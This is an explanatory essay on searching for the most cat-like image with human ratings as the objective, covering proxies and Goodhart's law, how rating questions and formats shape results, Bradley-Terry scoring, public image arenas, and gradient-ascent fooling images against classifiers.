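# Human ratings as the objective when an AI searches for a cat-like image

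## The test: asking an AI for the most cat-like image

One way to check whether an AI system has learned a human concept is to ask it for an extreme case. To test the concept of a cat, the system is asked to find the image that looks more like a cat than any other possible image, and people are then shown the result. The system passes if they see a cat and fails if they see something else, such as coloured static or an animal with too many eyes. Image classifiers, which are models that take an image and return a score for each label on a list, have sorted ordinary cat photographs well for more than a decade. Finding the most cat-like image is a different and harder task, and it requires a source of scores for ranking the images. One possible source is a crowd of taskers, people paid to do small judgment tasks, who would rate or compare the images.

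Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, described the test in December 2025 while taking questions after a talk. The talk drew on his essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, which criticises a central argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An audience member had suggested that classifiers cope with unfamiliar pictures because they only learn and never search, and that trouble starts once someone runs a search against them. Carlsmith mostly agreed. He said that a classifier may get ordinary cat pictures right, while a search for its "maximally cat picture" returns something weird. But he pointed out that ChatGPT returns a plain cat when asked for the same thing.

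The idea predates the talk. *damiensnyder's shortform* quotes a forum comment that proposed finding the image that most strongly triggers a classifier and checking whether this "perfect cat" looks like a cat to humans. The commenter wanted to test an optimistic conjecture that if the ideal cat found by machine looks right to us, then by analogy an ideal society found by machine might be pretty good too. damiensnyder came across the comment while reading about "siren worlds", bad futures that a search has selected for seeming ideal, and had already seen some of these images, which were usually "mutant cats with three faces and five eyes". damiensnyder left open whether such images are evidence about AI and human values or only a loose analogy, and people still argue about it.

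The same request has produced a plain cat from ChatGPT and a mutant from a search against a classifier. These results do not conflict, because the two systems do different things with the request.

### Target, proxy and objective function

The target is the property we want the image to have, which here is looking like a cat. That property can't be measured directly, so a search has to use a measurable stand-in, called a proxy. One proxy is a classifier's cat score. Another is the share of twenty taskers who answer "cat" after seeing the image for three seconds.

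The objective function is the rule that gives each candidate image a number, which the search tries to maximize. "The share of twenty taskers who say cat" is one such rule. "Taskers think it looks like a cat" becomes one only after someone decides how many people look, what question they read, and how to combine their answers.

A proxy can match the target on every image tested and still differ from it on others. For example, a crude classifier might give one point for each pointed ear, whisker and slit pupil. It would rank photographs of cats above those of teapots and most dogs, so a tester who used only ordinary photographs might find little wrong with it. But its highest score would go to a picture crammed with ears, whiskers and pupils. Real classifiers are far subtler, but they can also rank ordinary images well and still give their highest score to an image that doesn't look like a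 cat.

### The scorer and the procedure

Two choices define any version of the test. The first is who or what scores the images, which can be a classifier, a reward model (a model trained on human ratings to predict how people would rate a new image), or people. The second is whether to sample, which draws a typical image from a distribution, or to maximise, which means searching for the image with the highest score, however untypical it is.

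An image generator is a model that produces pictures, usually from a text prompt, by sampling. Training on a very large number of captioned images gives it an approximate distribution over pictures, and the prompt narrows this to pictures that would plausibly go with those words. Typing "maximally cat" as part of the prompt may make a fluffier cat or a tighter close-up more likely, but it doesn't make the generator search for the image that ranks highest on any scale.

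A little probability makes the difference exact. Write *x* for an image. A generator asked for a cat draws roughly from P(*x* | cat), the distribution of images among cat pictures. A classifier estimates P(cat | *x*), how likely the label is given the image. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(cat | *x*) = P(*x* | cat) · P(cat) / P(*x*)

The denominator, P(*x*), is how common the image is among all pictures. Dividing by it means that even an extremely rare image can get a near-perfect classifier score. For example, hardly any pictures show a body with three cat faces, so P(*x* | cat) is tiny for such a picture. But it is even rarer among pictures of things other than cats, so "cat" is a very safe label. A generator would almost never sample an image like this, but nothing in maximising the score keeps the search away from it. This is true even with a perfect classifier. A real one has seen almost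 no images of this kind in training, so its scores on them may also be wrong.

"Most cat-like" can also be confused with the most probable cat picture, the peak of P(*x* | cat). Finding that picture is also maximisation, but of typicality. The result might not be the picture people would pick as most like a cat, or even a good picture. Models that assign these probabilities can give very high probability to smooth, nearly featureless images, much as the most probable text under a language model can be very short.

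With three scorers and two procedures there are six versions of the test:

| Scorer | Sampling | Maximising |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier | Draw pictures from a generator until one gets the label "cat", and stop there. The likely result is an ordinary tabby. | Start from random pixels and keep changing them in whichever direction raises the cat score. The result can be a mutant, or nothing recognisable. |
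| Reward model | Generate 100 cat pictures and hold a lottery in which a higher predicted rating buys more tickets. The winner is probably a somewhat better cat than average. | Alter one picture until its predicted rating stops rising. If large eyes did well in the original ratings, the eyes may grow past anything a tasker would accept. |
| People | Show taskers 1,000 photographs, keep those that most of them call a cat, and draw one at random. | Have taskers choose the more cat-like of two pictures, make variants of the winner, and repeat until no variant beats it. |

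ChatGPT produced its plain cat by sampling, whereas the mutant images came from maximising a classifier's score. Because the procedures differ, comparing the images is weak evidence about whether people would make better scorers than a classifier. A better test would maximise the score both times, once with a classifier as the scorer and once with human raters.

The two procedures also overlap. Drawing ten pictures from a generator and keeping the highest-scoring one is a weak form of maximising, and doing the same with a million pictures is a much stronger form, though limited to pictures the generator can produce.

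### Why people are a natural scorer

Whether something "looks like a cat" is a fact about how people see. The essay *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby* says that each human has an implicit vision function, which maps what the eyes take in to meaningful symbols, and that the basic goal of computer vision is to give machines the same abilities. On that description, a classifier is an attempt to copy the function the tasker already has. If the two disagree over whether a strange image looks like a cat, the classifier is wrong more or less by definition.

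The cat test is an unusually easy case for human ratings, because an image that looks like a cat to everyone who examines it does look like a cat. By contrast, a bridge design can look sound to a hundred engineers and the bridge can still fall down, since whether it stands depends on the steel and the loads. A failure of human ratings on the cat test would therefore be more worrying than a failure on bridges.

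People can also label images that have no existing label. Engineers who train classifiers to withstand deliberately altered images usually assume that a slightly altered photograph keeps the original's label. A reader commenting on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a LessWrong post about how classifiers go wrong on such images, objects that this assumption is no use against a powerful optimiser that might produce anything, and considers querying humans directly during training. A pattern unlike any photograph in the training set has no original to take a label from, but a person can still look at it and say that it isn't a cat.

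Still, the taskers' answers are a proxy for how the image looks to people, since the objective function counts only particular people's clicks in reply to a particular question. Google DeepMind (2024) showed participants pairs of subtly altered pictures, neither of which looked anything like a cat, and asked which was more cat-like. Participants typically felt that they were choosing arbitrarily, but their choice rates were reliably above chance. Even with honest and careful raters, a count of choices can therefore favour an image that nobody would describe as looking like a cat.

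People also rate images slowly. A tasker who spends three seconds on each image rates 1,200 in an hour. The number of possible colour images at 256 by 256 pixels, with the usual 256 brightness levels for each of three colours, has about 473,000 digits. Any search, with or without people, can cover only a tiny fraction of them, so in practice "the most cat-like image" always means the best one that a limited search found.

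### Optimisation pressure and Goodhart's law

Optimisation pressure is how hard a search pushes the score up. One measure is the number of candidates tried, or the number of training steps if the search adjusts a generator. Optimisation pressure matters because a scorer that is trustworthy under light pressure can be useless under heavy pressure.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. A measure that tracks what you want tends to stop tracking it once people use it as a target. Suppose a call centre manager wants callers' problems solved and notices that the best staff close the most calls per hour. That figure is a fair guide to who is good at the job as long as nobody acts on it. Then the manager pays a bonus for closed calls. Staff begin to hurry people off the line and transfer difficult cases, so the figure climbs while fewer callers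 get help. The bonus changed the working habits that had linked closed calls to good service.

Something similar can happen in an image search without anyone changing their behaviour, as long as the scorer makes rare, large mistakes. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 does not look like a cat but scores higher than any real cat picture. The chance that a search over *n* candidates includes at least one such image is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*n*. For 100 candidates the chance is about 1%, so the winner is almost certainly a cat. For 100,000 candidates it is above 99.99%, so the winner is almost certainly not a cat. Both searches use the same scorer, which is right on 9,999 of every 10,000 images. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* makes the same point about actions, arguing that a function that is right virtually all the time on natural inputs is not safe for guiding an enormous search over unnatural ones.

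In a milder form of the problem, mistakes are common but small. Suppose each score is the image's true likeness to a cat plus an independent error, both follow a bell curve, and the errors have half the spread of the true values. In standard deviations of true likeness, with the average candidate at zero, the best-scoring of 10 candidates has an expected true likeness of about 1.4, and its score overstates that by about 0.3 on average. For the best-scoring of 1,000, the expected true likeness is about 2.9 and the overstatement about 0.7. With more candidates, the winning score becomes more misleading but the winning image still gets better, so choosing the top-scoring image works well as long as its exact score doesn't matter.

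How far one can push a search therefore depends a good deal on the scorer's worst mistakes, which average accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't reveal. There is some reason to hope that a crowd is closer to the mild case, since it is hard to imagine most of twenty people calling static a cat. Adding taskers also averages out the mistakes that differ from person to person, but not the ones they all share, and a long enough search will tend to select for those.

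## Writing the question and collecting the ratings

Two careful taskers can read the question "How cat-like is this image?" differently and give opposite answers about the same picture. A long search will then optimize the image for whichever reading most of the taskers happened to adopt.

### Four questions that sound alike

Someone looking for the most cat-like image could put any of these to the taskers:

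- Does this look like a cat?
- Is this a picture of a cat?
- Which of these is the more typical cat?
- Which of these pictures do you prefer?

People will nearly always rate a sharp photograph of a tabby above a photograph of a teapot, whichever of the questions they are asked. With odder pictures, the answers differ from question to question. The table compares four such pictures with the tabby, and its entries are guesses at what most people would say.

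| Picture | Looks like a cat? | Picture of a cat? | More typical than the tabby? | Preferred to the tabby? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat-shaped cake | Yes, if the baker was good | No, it is a picture of a cake | No, it isn't a cat | Quite often, because it is funny |
| Cat seen from behind | Doubtful, it could be a cushion | Yes | The animal may be, the view isn't | Rarely |
| Cartoon cat | Yes, at once | Yes, for most people | No, no cat has a head that size | Depends on who is looking |
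| Caricature of a cat | Yes, perhaps more than the tabby does | Yes | No | Depends on who is looking |

The cake looks like a cat, and the real cat seen from behind hardly does, but the caricature is the awkward case for a search. A caricaturist exaggerates whatever sets the subject apart, so the ears get sharper and the eyes larger. If taskers take "more like a cat" to mean "harder to mistake for anything else", they can rate the caricature above every photograph. If they take it to mean "closer to the cats I have met", the caricature loses. These two readings correspond roughly to P(cat | *x*) and P(*x* | cat). A caricature seems a defensible winner of the test as usually stated. A tester who would count it as a failure should tell the taskers before the search begins, because doing so afterwards looks like changing the criteria to reject the result.

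People do disagree about such pictures. Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, collected images through a public contest to find pictures that a machine had labelled wrongly. Professional raters then said whether the label applied, with "unsure" as a third option. They split or were unsure about whether "bird" applied to a painting of a bird, a sports team's bird mascot and a whole roast chicken. For 1,433 of the 2,781 "bird" entries, neither yes nor no got a two-thirds majority. The entrants had chosen hard cases, so ordinary photographs would produce far less disagreement. But a search also turns up odd images, so its results may be more like the contest entries than like ordinary photographs.

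Rewording the task also changed the results. One group judged whether the label was in the image, while another saw a machine's answer and judged whether it was right. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the verdict changed for 35.8% of the 8,326 image-label pairs that both groups rated. Almost all the changes were into or out of "ambiguous", and only 15 pairs went from a clear yes to a clear no or the reverse. The wording may not explain all of the difference, because the second group was made up of different people and included no Canadians. Still, a tester who scores images by the share of "yes" answers should expect a change of phrasing to reorder the doubtful images but have little effect on the clear ones.

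### When ratings define the target

The choice between "looks like a cat" and "is a picture of a cat" also determines what the ratings are worth. Philosophers call a property response-dependent if having it is a matter of how suitable people respond to the thing in suitable conditions. Mark Johnston introduced the term in 1989. On his later formulation, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* sets out, a property F is response-dependent if the following holds necessarily and we can know it just by reflecting on the concept:

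*x* is F if and only if *x* is disposed to produce response R in subjects S under conditions C.

Colour is the standard example. A tomato is red if and only if it tends to look red to people with normal eyesight in normal light.

An "if and only if" statement leaves open which side explains the other. Crispin Wright, who has done much to develop the idea, takes this point from Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, where Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love exactly the pious actions. Euthyphro thinks an action is pious because the gods love it, whereas Socrates thinks the gods love it because it is pious. Wright argues that colour fits Euthyphro's pattern, since our best judgements settle what is red. Shape fits Socrates' pattern, since anyone can measure the sides and angles of a tile, and if it looks square but the measurements show otherwise, we go by the measurements.

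Wright states his version with the conditions in front. For the cat test it would read:

If a suitable viewer sees *x* in suitable conditions, then *x* looks like a cat if and only if the viewer judges that it does.

This seems right, or very nearly. But viewers can be wrong about whether an image "is a picture of a cat". An attentive viewer in perfect light may sincerely judge that the photograph of the cake shows a cat, when the object photographed was sponge and icing. Cutting it open would have revealed the mistake. If a thousand suitable viewers have said that the cake "looks like a cat", no comparable test could show that it doesn't.

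If the target is looking like a cat, good ratings come close to defining it. They can still miss it because only a few of the suitable viewers gave ratings, or because the conditions were faulty. If the target is being a picture of a cat, the same ratings are only evidence. They are usually excellent evidence, since convincing cat-shaped cakes are rare, but a search that maximises the ratings does not penalise pictures of them. Preference also depends on people's responses, and a crowd can hardly be wrong about which picture it prefers, but preference is a different target. Typicality depends on people's responses if "typical" means what people think of as typical, but not if it means what most cats are actually like, which someone could find out by counting.

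One objection to response-dependence is that people can be wrong about looks too. A tasker might glance at a picture, say it looks like a cat, and only later notice the fifth leg. A defender can reply that the glance wasn't a suitable condition for judging, and that the tasker's own second look corrected the mistake. I think this reply works, but it shows how heavily the view depends on what counts as "suitable".

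Wright also limits how we may define the word. The conditions can't be "whatever it takes to get the right answer", because then the formula is true of everything and therefore uninformative. They also can't presuppose the fact that the judgement is supposed to settle. A tester who defines suitable viewers as those who can see that the mutant isn't a cat breaks both rules.

Screening taskers can lead to a milder form of this mistake. *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, admits annotators only after training and a test against reference answers. That is sensible for a task with a detailed scoring guide. For the cat test, a screen using obvious cases such as tabbies and teapots would exclude people who aren't looking at the images. But if the screen included the cartoon and the cat seen from behind, it would also exclude people who disagree with the tester. The twenty raters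 would then repeat the tester's own opinion, and the tester would mistake it for independent data.

### Suitable viewers and suitable conditions

To judge colour, Wright requires an attentive viewer with normal eyesight and an object in full view, fairly still, in light like that outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer's day. He wants conditions that are statistically normal, not ideal. A test of cat-likeness needs a similar list covering viewing time, screen, instructions and the choice of viewers, but some of these have no obvious normal value.

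One choice is how long people see each cat image. *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) is an early standardised test of whether generated images pass as real. One version limits viewing time and adjusts the limit to find the exposure at which a generator's images start to pass for real, for example 250 milliseconds. A cheaper version has no time limit and counts how often people mistake fake images for real ones or real ones for fake. A body with three cat faces might well pass as a cat at a quarter of a second and fail at ten seconds, while a cat seen from behind might fail at first and pass once the viewer makes out a tail. People normally look at pictures for as long as they like, so a minimum of a few seconds and no maximum seems the best default, though ratings collected at 250 milliseconds would be just as valid.

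The screen matters because a small image hides errors. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier work in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* and found one study that showed every image at 256 by 256 pixels and others that mixed resolutions across generators. With mixed resolutions, an image can win because it is sharper. According to its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, serves every image at 1024 by 1024 pixels and accepts a vote only after a minimum time with each picture. A tasker can still follow both rules while viewing the images on a phone at arm's length.

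Instructions can narrow a vague question. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) had people compare two images on a single named quality. When that quality was how well the image fits the prompt, they used a checklist and were told to ignore style. Instructions for a cat test could similarly say that drawings count, that raters should ignore how attractive the picture is, and that "neither looks like a cat" is an acceptable answer. Without that last option, people have to pick an image even when neither looks anything like a cat, as the Google DeepMind participants did.

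The choice of viewers can change the scores a lot. Otani and colleagues posted one task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and varied only who was allowed to take it. Three people rated how real each of 200 images looked on a scale from 1 to 5. Half were photographs and half came from the image generator Stable Diffusion.

| Who could take part | Generated images, mean score | Photographs, mean score | Median seconds per task |
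| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults with over 5,000 completed tasks and 99% approval | 3.81 | 4.78 | 12 |
| The same, in an English-speaking country | 2.83 | 4.43 | 16 |
| The same, after a three-question skills test | 2.71 | 4.32 | 20 |
| Adults with the marketplace's "Master" status | 2.65 | 4.58 | 25 |

Adding the location rule lowered the ratings of the generated images by almost a full point. The least restricted group was also the fastest and the least consistent, and Otani and colleagues suspect that many of its members weren't paying attention. The drop therefore doesn't show that people in other countries see these images differently.

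Attentive raters can also disagree. For one drawing of a bird, Parrish and colleagues report that two-thirds of the American raters accepted the label "bird", 60% of the Canadians rejected it, and every Indian rater was unsure. Only a handful of people in each country saw the drawing, so the exact shares mean little, but the raters were professionals, and a unanimous "unsure" doesn't look like carelessness. If suitable viewers really are divided, the fact that the drawing looks like a bird to most of the Americans asked may be all there is to know. This problem doesn't arise with images that are clearly cats. A cautious tester could require a high score from each group separately, which would stop a search from raising its score with one group at the expense of another.

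### Yes/no answers and numerical scales

The tester also has to choose what form the answers take. Yes/no is the simplest. It is quick, everyone understands it, and the share of taskers who say "cat" is easy to interpret. But nearly everyone says yes to every clear photograph of a cat, so yes/no answers can't rank the top candidates.

Adding taskers reduces the sampling error only slowly. If a share *p* of all suitable viewers would say yes and *n* of them answer, the standard error of the measured share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.95 and 20 taskers, this is about 0.05. An image with a true rate of 95% will get 20 out of 20 more than a third of the time and 18 or fewer about a quarter of the time. To separate it reliably from an image with a true rate of 97%, a tester would need about 770 taskers for each image. A search that compares many candidates will also favour images that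 scored above their true rate by chance.

A scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10 leaves more room, at least in principle. In practice one tasker's 7 is another's 9, and someone who gives the first good tabby a 10 has nothing left for a better one. Labels matter a good deal here. Otani and colleagues tried generic labels of the usual kind against specific ones, such as whether the image looks like a real photograph or AI-generated. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

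α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than if someone had shuffled their answers among the images. Specific labels raised it from 0.18 to 0.39 for realism, and from 0.07 to 0.26 for how well the image matched its caption. These are large improvements, but agreement is still poor.

Whether a scale works better than yes/no answers depends on what people are judging. Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, had the same six professional annotators rate generated images in several formats. When they judged whether the writing in an image was correct, agreement (alpha) was 0.63 with yes/no answers, 0.81 with a five-point scale and 0.89 when they marked each word separately. A sign with one misspelt word is only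 partly correct, so in a yes/no format some people accept it and others reject it. For artefacts, which are visible structural errors such as a duplicated limb, alpha was only 0.39 with the five-point scale. It rose to 0.82 when the annotators painted over the faulty areas and the researchers used the painted share of the image as the score.

Eldesokey and colleagues also report that extreme disagreement about artefacts fell from 62.2% of images to zero with painting. I would put less weight on this figure. They call a disagreement extreme when two annotators differ by at least 40% of the scoring range. On a five-point scale that is two points, which is easy to reach. If the range for painting is the whole picture, one annotator would have to mark an extra 40% of it, and an artefact such as a sixth toe covers far less than that.

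Reference pictures helped when people lacked knowledge of the subject. When people were asked whether an image showed the right landmark, artistic style or named character, 63% of their answers were "unsure". Showing them three reference pictures reduced this to 2.5%. Taskers hardly need reference pictures for cats, except perhaps for hairless breeds. Supplying them would also change the question to whether the image looks like *these* cats, so whoever chose the pictures would partly decide what the AI searches for.

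Formats can also be combined. In *TerraVis* (2026), which tests whether generated scenes obey the ordinary rules of the physical world, taskers first say whether they see any violation, then rate the image from 1 to 5. For the cat test, a similar yes/no question works well for removing images of teapots and static, and another format can then rank the rest.

### Pairwise choices and the Bradley-Terry model

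Pairwise choice is the natural format for that ranking. A tasker who would say yes to two excellent tabbies can still pick the more cat-like one, without having to decide what a 7 means on a rating scale. If three-quarters of people would pick the same tabby, 30 choices are usually enough to show it.

The drawback of pairwise comparison is that each choice is only relative. Otani and colleagues rejected it for their own protocol because an image can win just by being paired with a weak one, and because scores from different years aren't comparable if the images used for comparison change. Comparing every pair also takes a long time. A thousand images make 499,500 pairs, which would take one tasker more than 400 hours at three seconds each.

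The Bradley-Terry model makes most of those pairs unnecessary. It gives each image a single score and predicts every choice from the difference between two scores. If image A has score *a* and image B has score *b*, then

P(A beats B) = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*)

Dividing this by the probability that B wins and taking the natural logarithm gives a simpler statement, which is that the log of the odds equals the score gap:

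ln [P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)] = *a* − *b*

Suppose taskers prefer A to B in 75 of 100 choices. The odds are 75 to 25, or 3, so *a* − *b* = ln 3, about 1.10. Suppose they also prefer B to C in 60 of 100. The odds are 1.5, so *b* − *c* = ln 1.5, about 0.41. Nobody has compared A with C, but we can add the two gaps to get *a* − *c* = ln 3 + ln 1.5 = ln 4.5, about 1.50. A should therefore beat C at odds of 4.5 to 1, which is 4.5/5.5 of the time, or about 82%. This prediction is fairly rough because each gap is estimated from only 100 choices, and its 95% interval runs from about 71% to 89%.

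Only the gaps between scores matter, so one image's score can be fixed at zero. With many images and an uneven set of comparisons, a computer finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If A beats a teapot in 100 of 100 choices, the best-fitting gap is infinite, and further wins can't show whether A is a good image of a cat or just an image of a cat. Badly matched pairs therefore bring back the problem of saturation, so it is better to compare images whose scores are already close.

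The model also assumes that a single number per image is enough to predict people's choices, which isn't always true. Suppose taskers prefer A to B for its ears, B to C for its pose and C to A for its fur, each time in 60 of 100 choices. These choices are intransitive, meaning they run in a circle. Each image wins 100 of its 200 comparisons, so the fitted scores are all equal and the model predicts a 50-50 split for every pair instead of the actual 60-40. This can happen even when every tasker is consistent. If one person ranks the images A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A.

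The model can fit badly even when the preferences don't form a circle. Suppose that, as in the worked example, taskers choose A over B in 75 of 100 comparisons and B over C in 60 of 100, but they now also compare A with C and choose A in only 55 of 100 instead of the predicted 82. B and C have each won 85 of their 200 comparisons, so the model gives them the same score even though B beat C by 60 to 40. A tester can catch this by holding back some comparisons and checking the model's predictions against them. If the top images really do form a circle, no image is the most cat-like by pairwise choice, and a search that keeps replacing the current winner with whatever beats it could cycle through the same images forever.

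Rankings can also be less accurate when some candidates are compared more often than others. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test of several rating systems. Researchers gave the systems part of the data from two crowdsourced comparisons of AI models, then checked the resulting rankings against the rest. Bradley-Terry was accurate only when every model had taken part in about the same number of comparisons. Glicko, a system from competitive gaming, worked better when the numbers were uneven. They are naturally uneven in an image search, because the tester keeps comparing the promising candidates.

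### What agreement between taskers tells us

For a long time, researchers who had people rate generated images gave readers almost no way to judge the ratings. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on text-to-image generation. Of the 20 that included a human evaluation, four said how many ratings each image received, and none reported how well the raters agreed. In the related field of image captioning, only 6 of 94 papers with human evaluation gave an agreement figure, according to *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (2024).

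Several papers from 2026 do report agreement between raters. For *KnowVis*, three people independently rated each image on five-point scales, with an alpha of 0.72. Their scores were identical in 57% of cases, differed by one point in 30%, and differed by two or more in about 13%. Taskers for *TerraVis* reached 0.69 on one set of prompts and 0.51 on another. But practice remains uneven. The raters for *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) were twelve unpaid students from the researchers' own group, who already knew that the study was about stereotypes. The paper discloses this, and the raters couldn't see which version of each prompt had produced which image, but students from one laboratory poorly represent viewers in general.

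Agreement figures are also easy to misread, especially raw percentages. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026), raters answered two yes/no questions about each image and agreed unanimously 80.3% of the time. Three people who answered without looking at the images, each choosing "yes" at random 93% of the time, would also be unanimous about 80% of the time.

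Alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it can be low even when taskers agree on most images. Suppose a thousand clear cat photographs each have a true yes rate of 95%. Any two taskers will agree on about 90% of them, yet alpha will be close to zero. This isn't the taskers' fault. The few "no" answers are scattered at random because the images don't differ in any way that a yes/no question can detect. *TerraVis* reports Gwet's AC1 for its yes/no question, and AC1 is less sensitive to such lopsided answers. Alpha also depends on the images in other rating formats. Otani and colleagues used the same protocol throughout and got an alpha for realism of 0.41 on everyday captions but 0.13 on DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Agreement may fall in the same way as a search moves from ordinary cats to strange ones, so a tester should measure it again on the images the search returns.

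Low agreement can mean that people are careless or that they see the image differently. More taskers and better screening reduce careless errors, but screening also hides real differences of opinion. Showing the same person the same image twice can help tell the two apart. A careless tasker will often contradict the earlier answer, whereas someone who sincerely thinks a cartoon doesn't look like a cat will say so again.

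Confidence ratings help as well. In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), three people chose which of two images had the more negative mood and then rated how sure they were. If raters disagree and are all sure of themselves, they probably interpreted the images differently. If they agree without being sure, as one would expect with the final candidates in a cat search, the difference between the images is probably real but slight.

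The number of taskers per image depends mostly on budget. Otani and colleagues collected 60 ratings for each of a few images, then drew small random subsets of those ratings. With very few ratings per image, they sometimes got the absurd result that generated pictures matched their captions better than real photographs did. *Q-Eval-100K* (2025), a dataset of rated images and videos, cites a recommendation of 15 raters per item from the International Telecommunication Union, a standards body, but calls it impractical at that scale. It used an average of at least 3 on training items and 12 on test items, and still cost about $150,000. A good rating format reduces the number of taskers needed. In experiments by Eldesokey and colleagues, painting over artefacts gave stable agreement with four annotators, while the five-point scale was still unstable with six.

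### Attention, pay and AI help

Raters who are paid a fixed amount per image can earn more per hour by spending less time looking at each one. Otani and colleagues paid $0.05 for a task with a median time of 18 seconds, or about $10 an hour for steady work. *DynT2I-Eval* reports paying about the same hourly rate. A rater who clicks without looking can finish the 18-second task in 3 seconds and make $60 an hour. Paying by the hour removes that incentive but rewards working slowly. To limit fatigue, *Q-Eval-100K* required raters to take a half-hour break after every 30 items.

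Attention checks catch the most careless raters. *Culture in Action* (2025), which recruited raters through Prolific, told them to select a particular number, repeated some questions to test consistency, and asked for a written explanation of any errors in the image. A cat test could include an obvious teapot every twenty images or so. That would catch raters who aren't looking at the images, but not those who don't look closely enough to count the legs, so some of the checks should be images with a single error that is clear once noticed.

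Taskers who let an AI model answer for them are harder to deal with. Automation has been common among crowdworkers for years, and Otani and colleagues noticed many submissions that seemed to come from automated tools. A current AI model can describe a picture, pass a teapot check and explain fluently what is wrong with the fourth paw. It would also give much the same answer to every tasker who used it, which would raise agreement between raters. If twenty taskers did this, the tester would be paying twenty people for what is effectively one model's rating. The tester would believe that people were scoring the images, but the search would be optimizing for the model's ratings, including any errors caused by its blind spots.

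High agreement and perfect scores on attention checks don't protect against this problem. A better check would use pictures on which people and machines are known to differ. Parrish and colleagues found 710 image-label pairs on which the human raters had a clear verdict and all six of their vision models got it wrong. Those models date from 2015 to 2022, and newer ones would probably get many of the pairs right, so the pictures would need to be replaced constantly. For the last few rounds of a search, when the stakes are highest and few images are left, it may be simpler to have people rate the images in person under supervision.

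### Public image arenas

The largest collections of human choices between generated images now come from arenas, websites where people see two images made from the same prompt and vote for one. Arena (2026) listed 953,510 votes on 88 models in the art category of its text-to-image leaderboard at the end of November. Arena's *FAQ* says it uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn votes into scores. Artificial Analysis uses the same model with votes from prescreened evaluators. Artificial Analysis hides the image models' names until the evaluators vote and randomizes which image appears on the left.

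Arenas report scores on the Elo scale used in chess, where a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The gap of ln 3 between A and B above would be 191 points. Developers advertise these scores. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a gain of 79 points over the previous model, which means that voters should prefer the new model's images about 61% of the time. The top two models on Arena's art list were only 4 points apart, so voters should prefer the first about 50.6% of the time. Being confident that such a small gap was real would take roughly 30,000 direct votes between the two. Ranks further down can be even less certain. On LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025), as the site was then called, the model listed fifth could have been anywhere from fourth to tenth. Artificial Analysis warns that its own margins may be slightly too narrow, because it calculates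 them as if votes were independent, even when several come from one person or one prompt.

Voters in an arena choose the image they prefer, so the scores partly reflect their taste, and the cat-shaped cake might do very well. The arena also scores generators rather than single images. The same method would suit the cat test if the tester entered individual images, asked which looks more like a cat, and let taskers reject both.

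The remaining obstacle is the number of votes. Arena's votes give each model more than 21,000 appearances on average. Giving each of 100,000 candidate images that many appearances would take about a billion votes. A rough ranking is much cheaper. At 20 appearances per image, it would take a million votes, which at three seconds a vote and $10 an hour would cost a little over $8,000. Those votes would be enough to discard the bad candidates, but far too few to identify the most cat-like of the best hundred.

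## Searching for the image: a classifier's score against people's choices

A search for the most cat-like image needs a way to decide what to try next. When a classifier scores the images, a computer can calculate how to change every pixel to raise the score. When people judge the images instead, they can say which of two looks more like a cat, but not how much slightly brightening one pixel in the left ear would help.

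### Climbing a classifier's score

Modern image classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to suit the images. Gradient ascent does the opposite, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting one image to suit the classifier:

1. Start from any image, such as plain grey with a little random noise.
2. Run the classifier and read off its cat score, *s*(*x*).
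3. Work backwards through the arithmetic to find how much the score would change if each pixel value rose slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient, ∇*s*(*x*).
4. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the score, then go back to step 2.

In symbols, with η for the step size, each round replaces *x* with *x* + η∇*s*(*x*).

The search is powerful because it can change every number in the image at once. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. Suppose changing one of them by a single brightness level, in whichever direction raises the cat score, adds 0.0001 to that score. Changing all of them adds almost 20. Classifiers turn scores into probabilities by taking exponentials, so if the other labels' scores stay the same, the odds of "cat" rise by a factor of e^19.7, or roughly 350 million. A viewer would hardly notice the change. Real networks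 aren't this simple, but the example shows why a search can reach a huge score without drawing anything recognizable.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, tried this on AlexNet, a classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs with 1,000 labels. They started from the average training photograph plus a little noise and adjusted the image until the classifier gave the chosen label a probability of 99.99%. Most of the images were unrecognisable. A penalty on large pixel values made them easier to recognise but slightly lowered their scores.

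They also searched by evolution, which needs only the score and not the gradient. The computer made random changes to an image and kept the new version if it scored higher than the previous best for any label. When each pixel could change independently, the result was coloured static, and after 20,000 generations 45 of the 1,000 labels had an image that scored at least 99%. In a second version, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. After 5,000 generations, the best image for a typical label scored 88%. People wouldn't have guessed the labels of these images either, but they could often see the connection once told. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the animal's orange and the water's blue.

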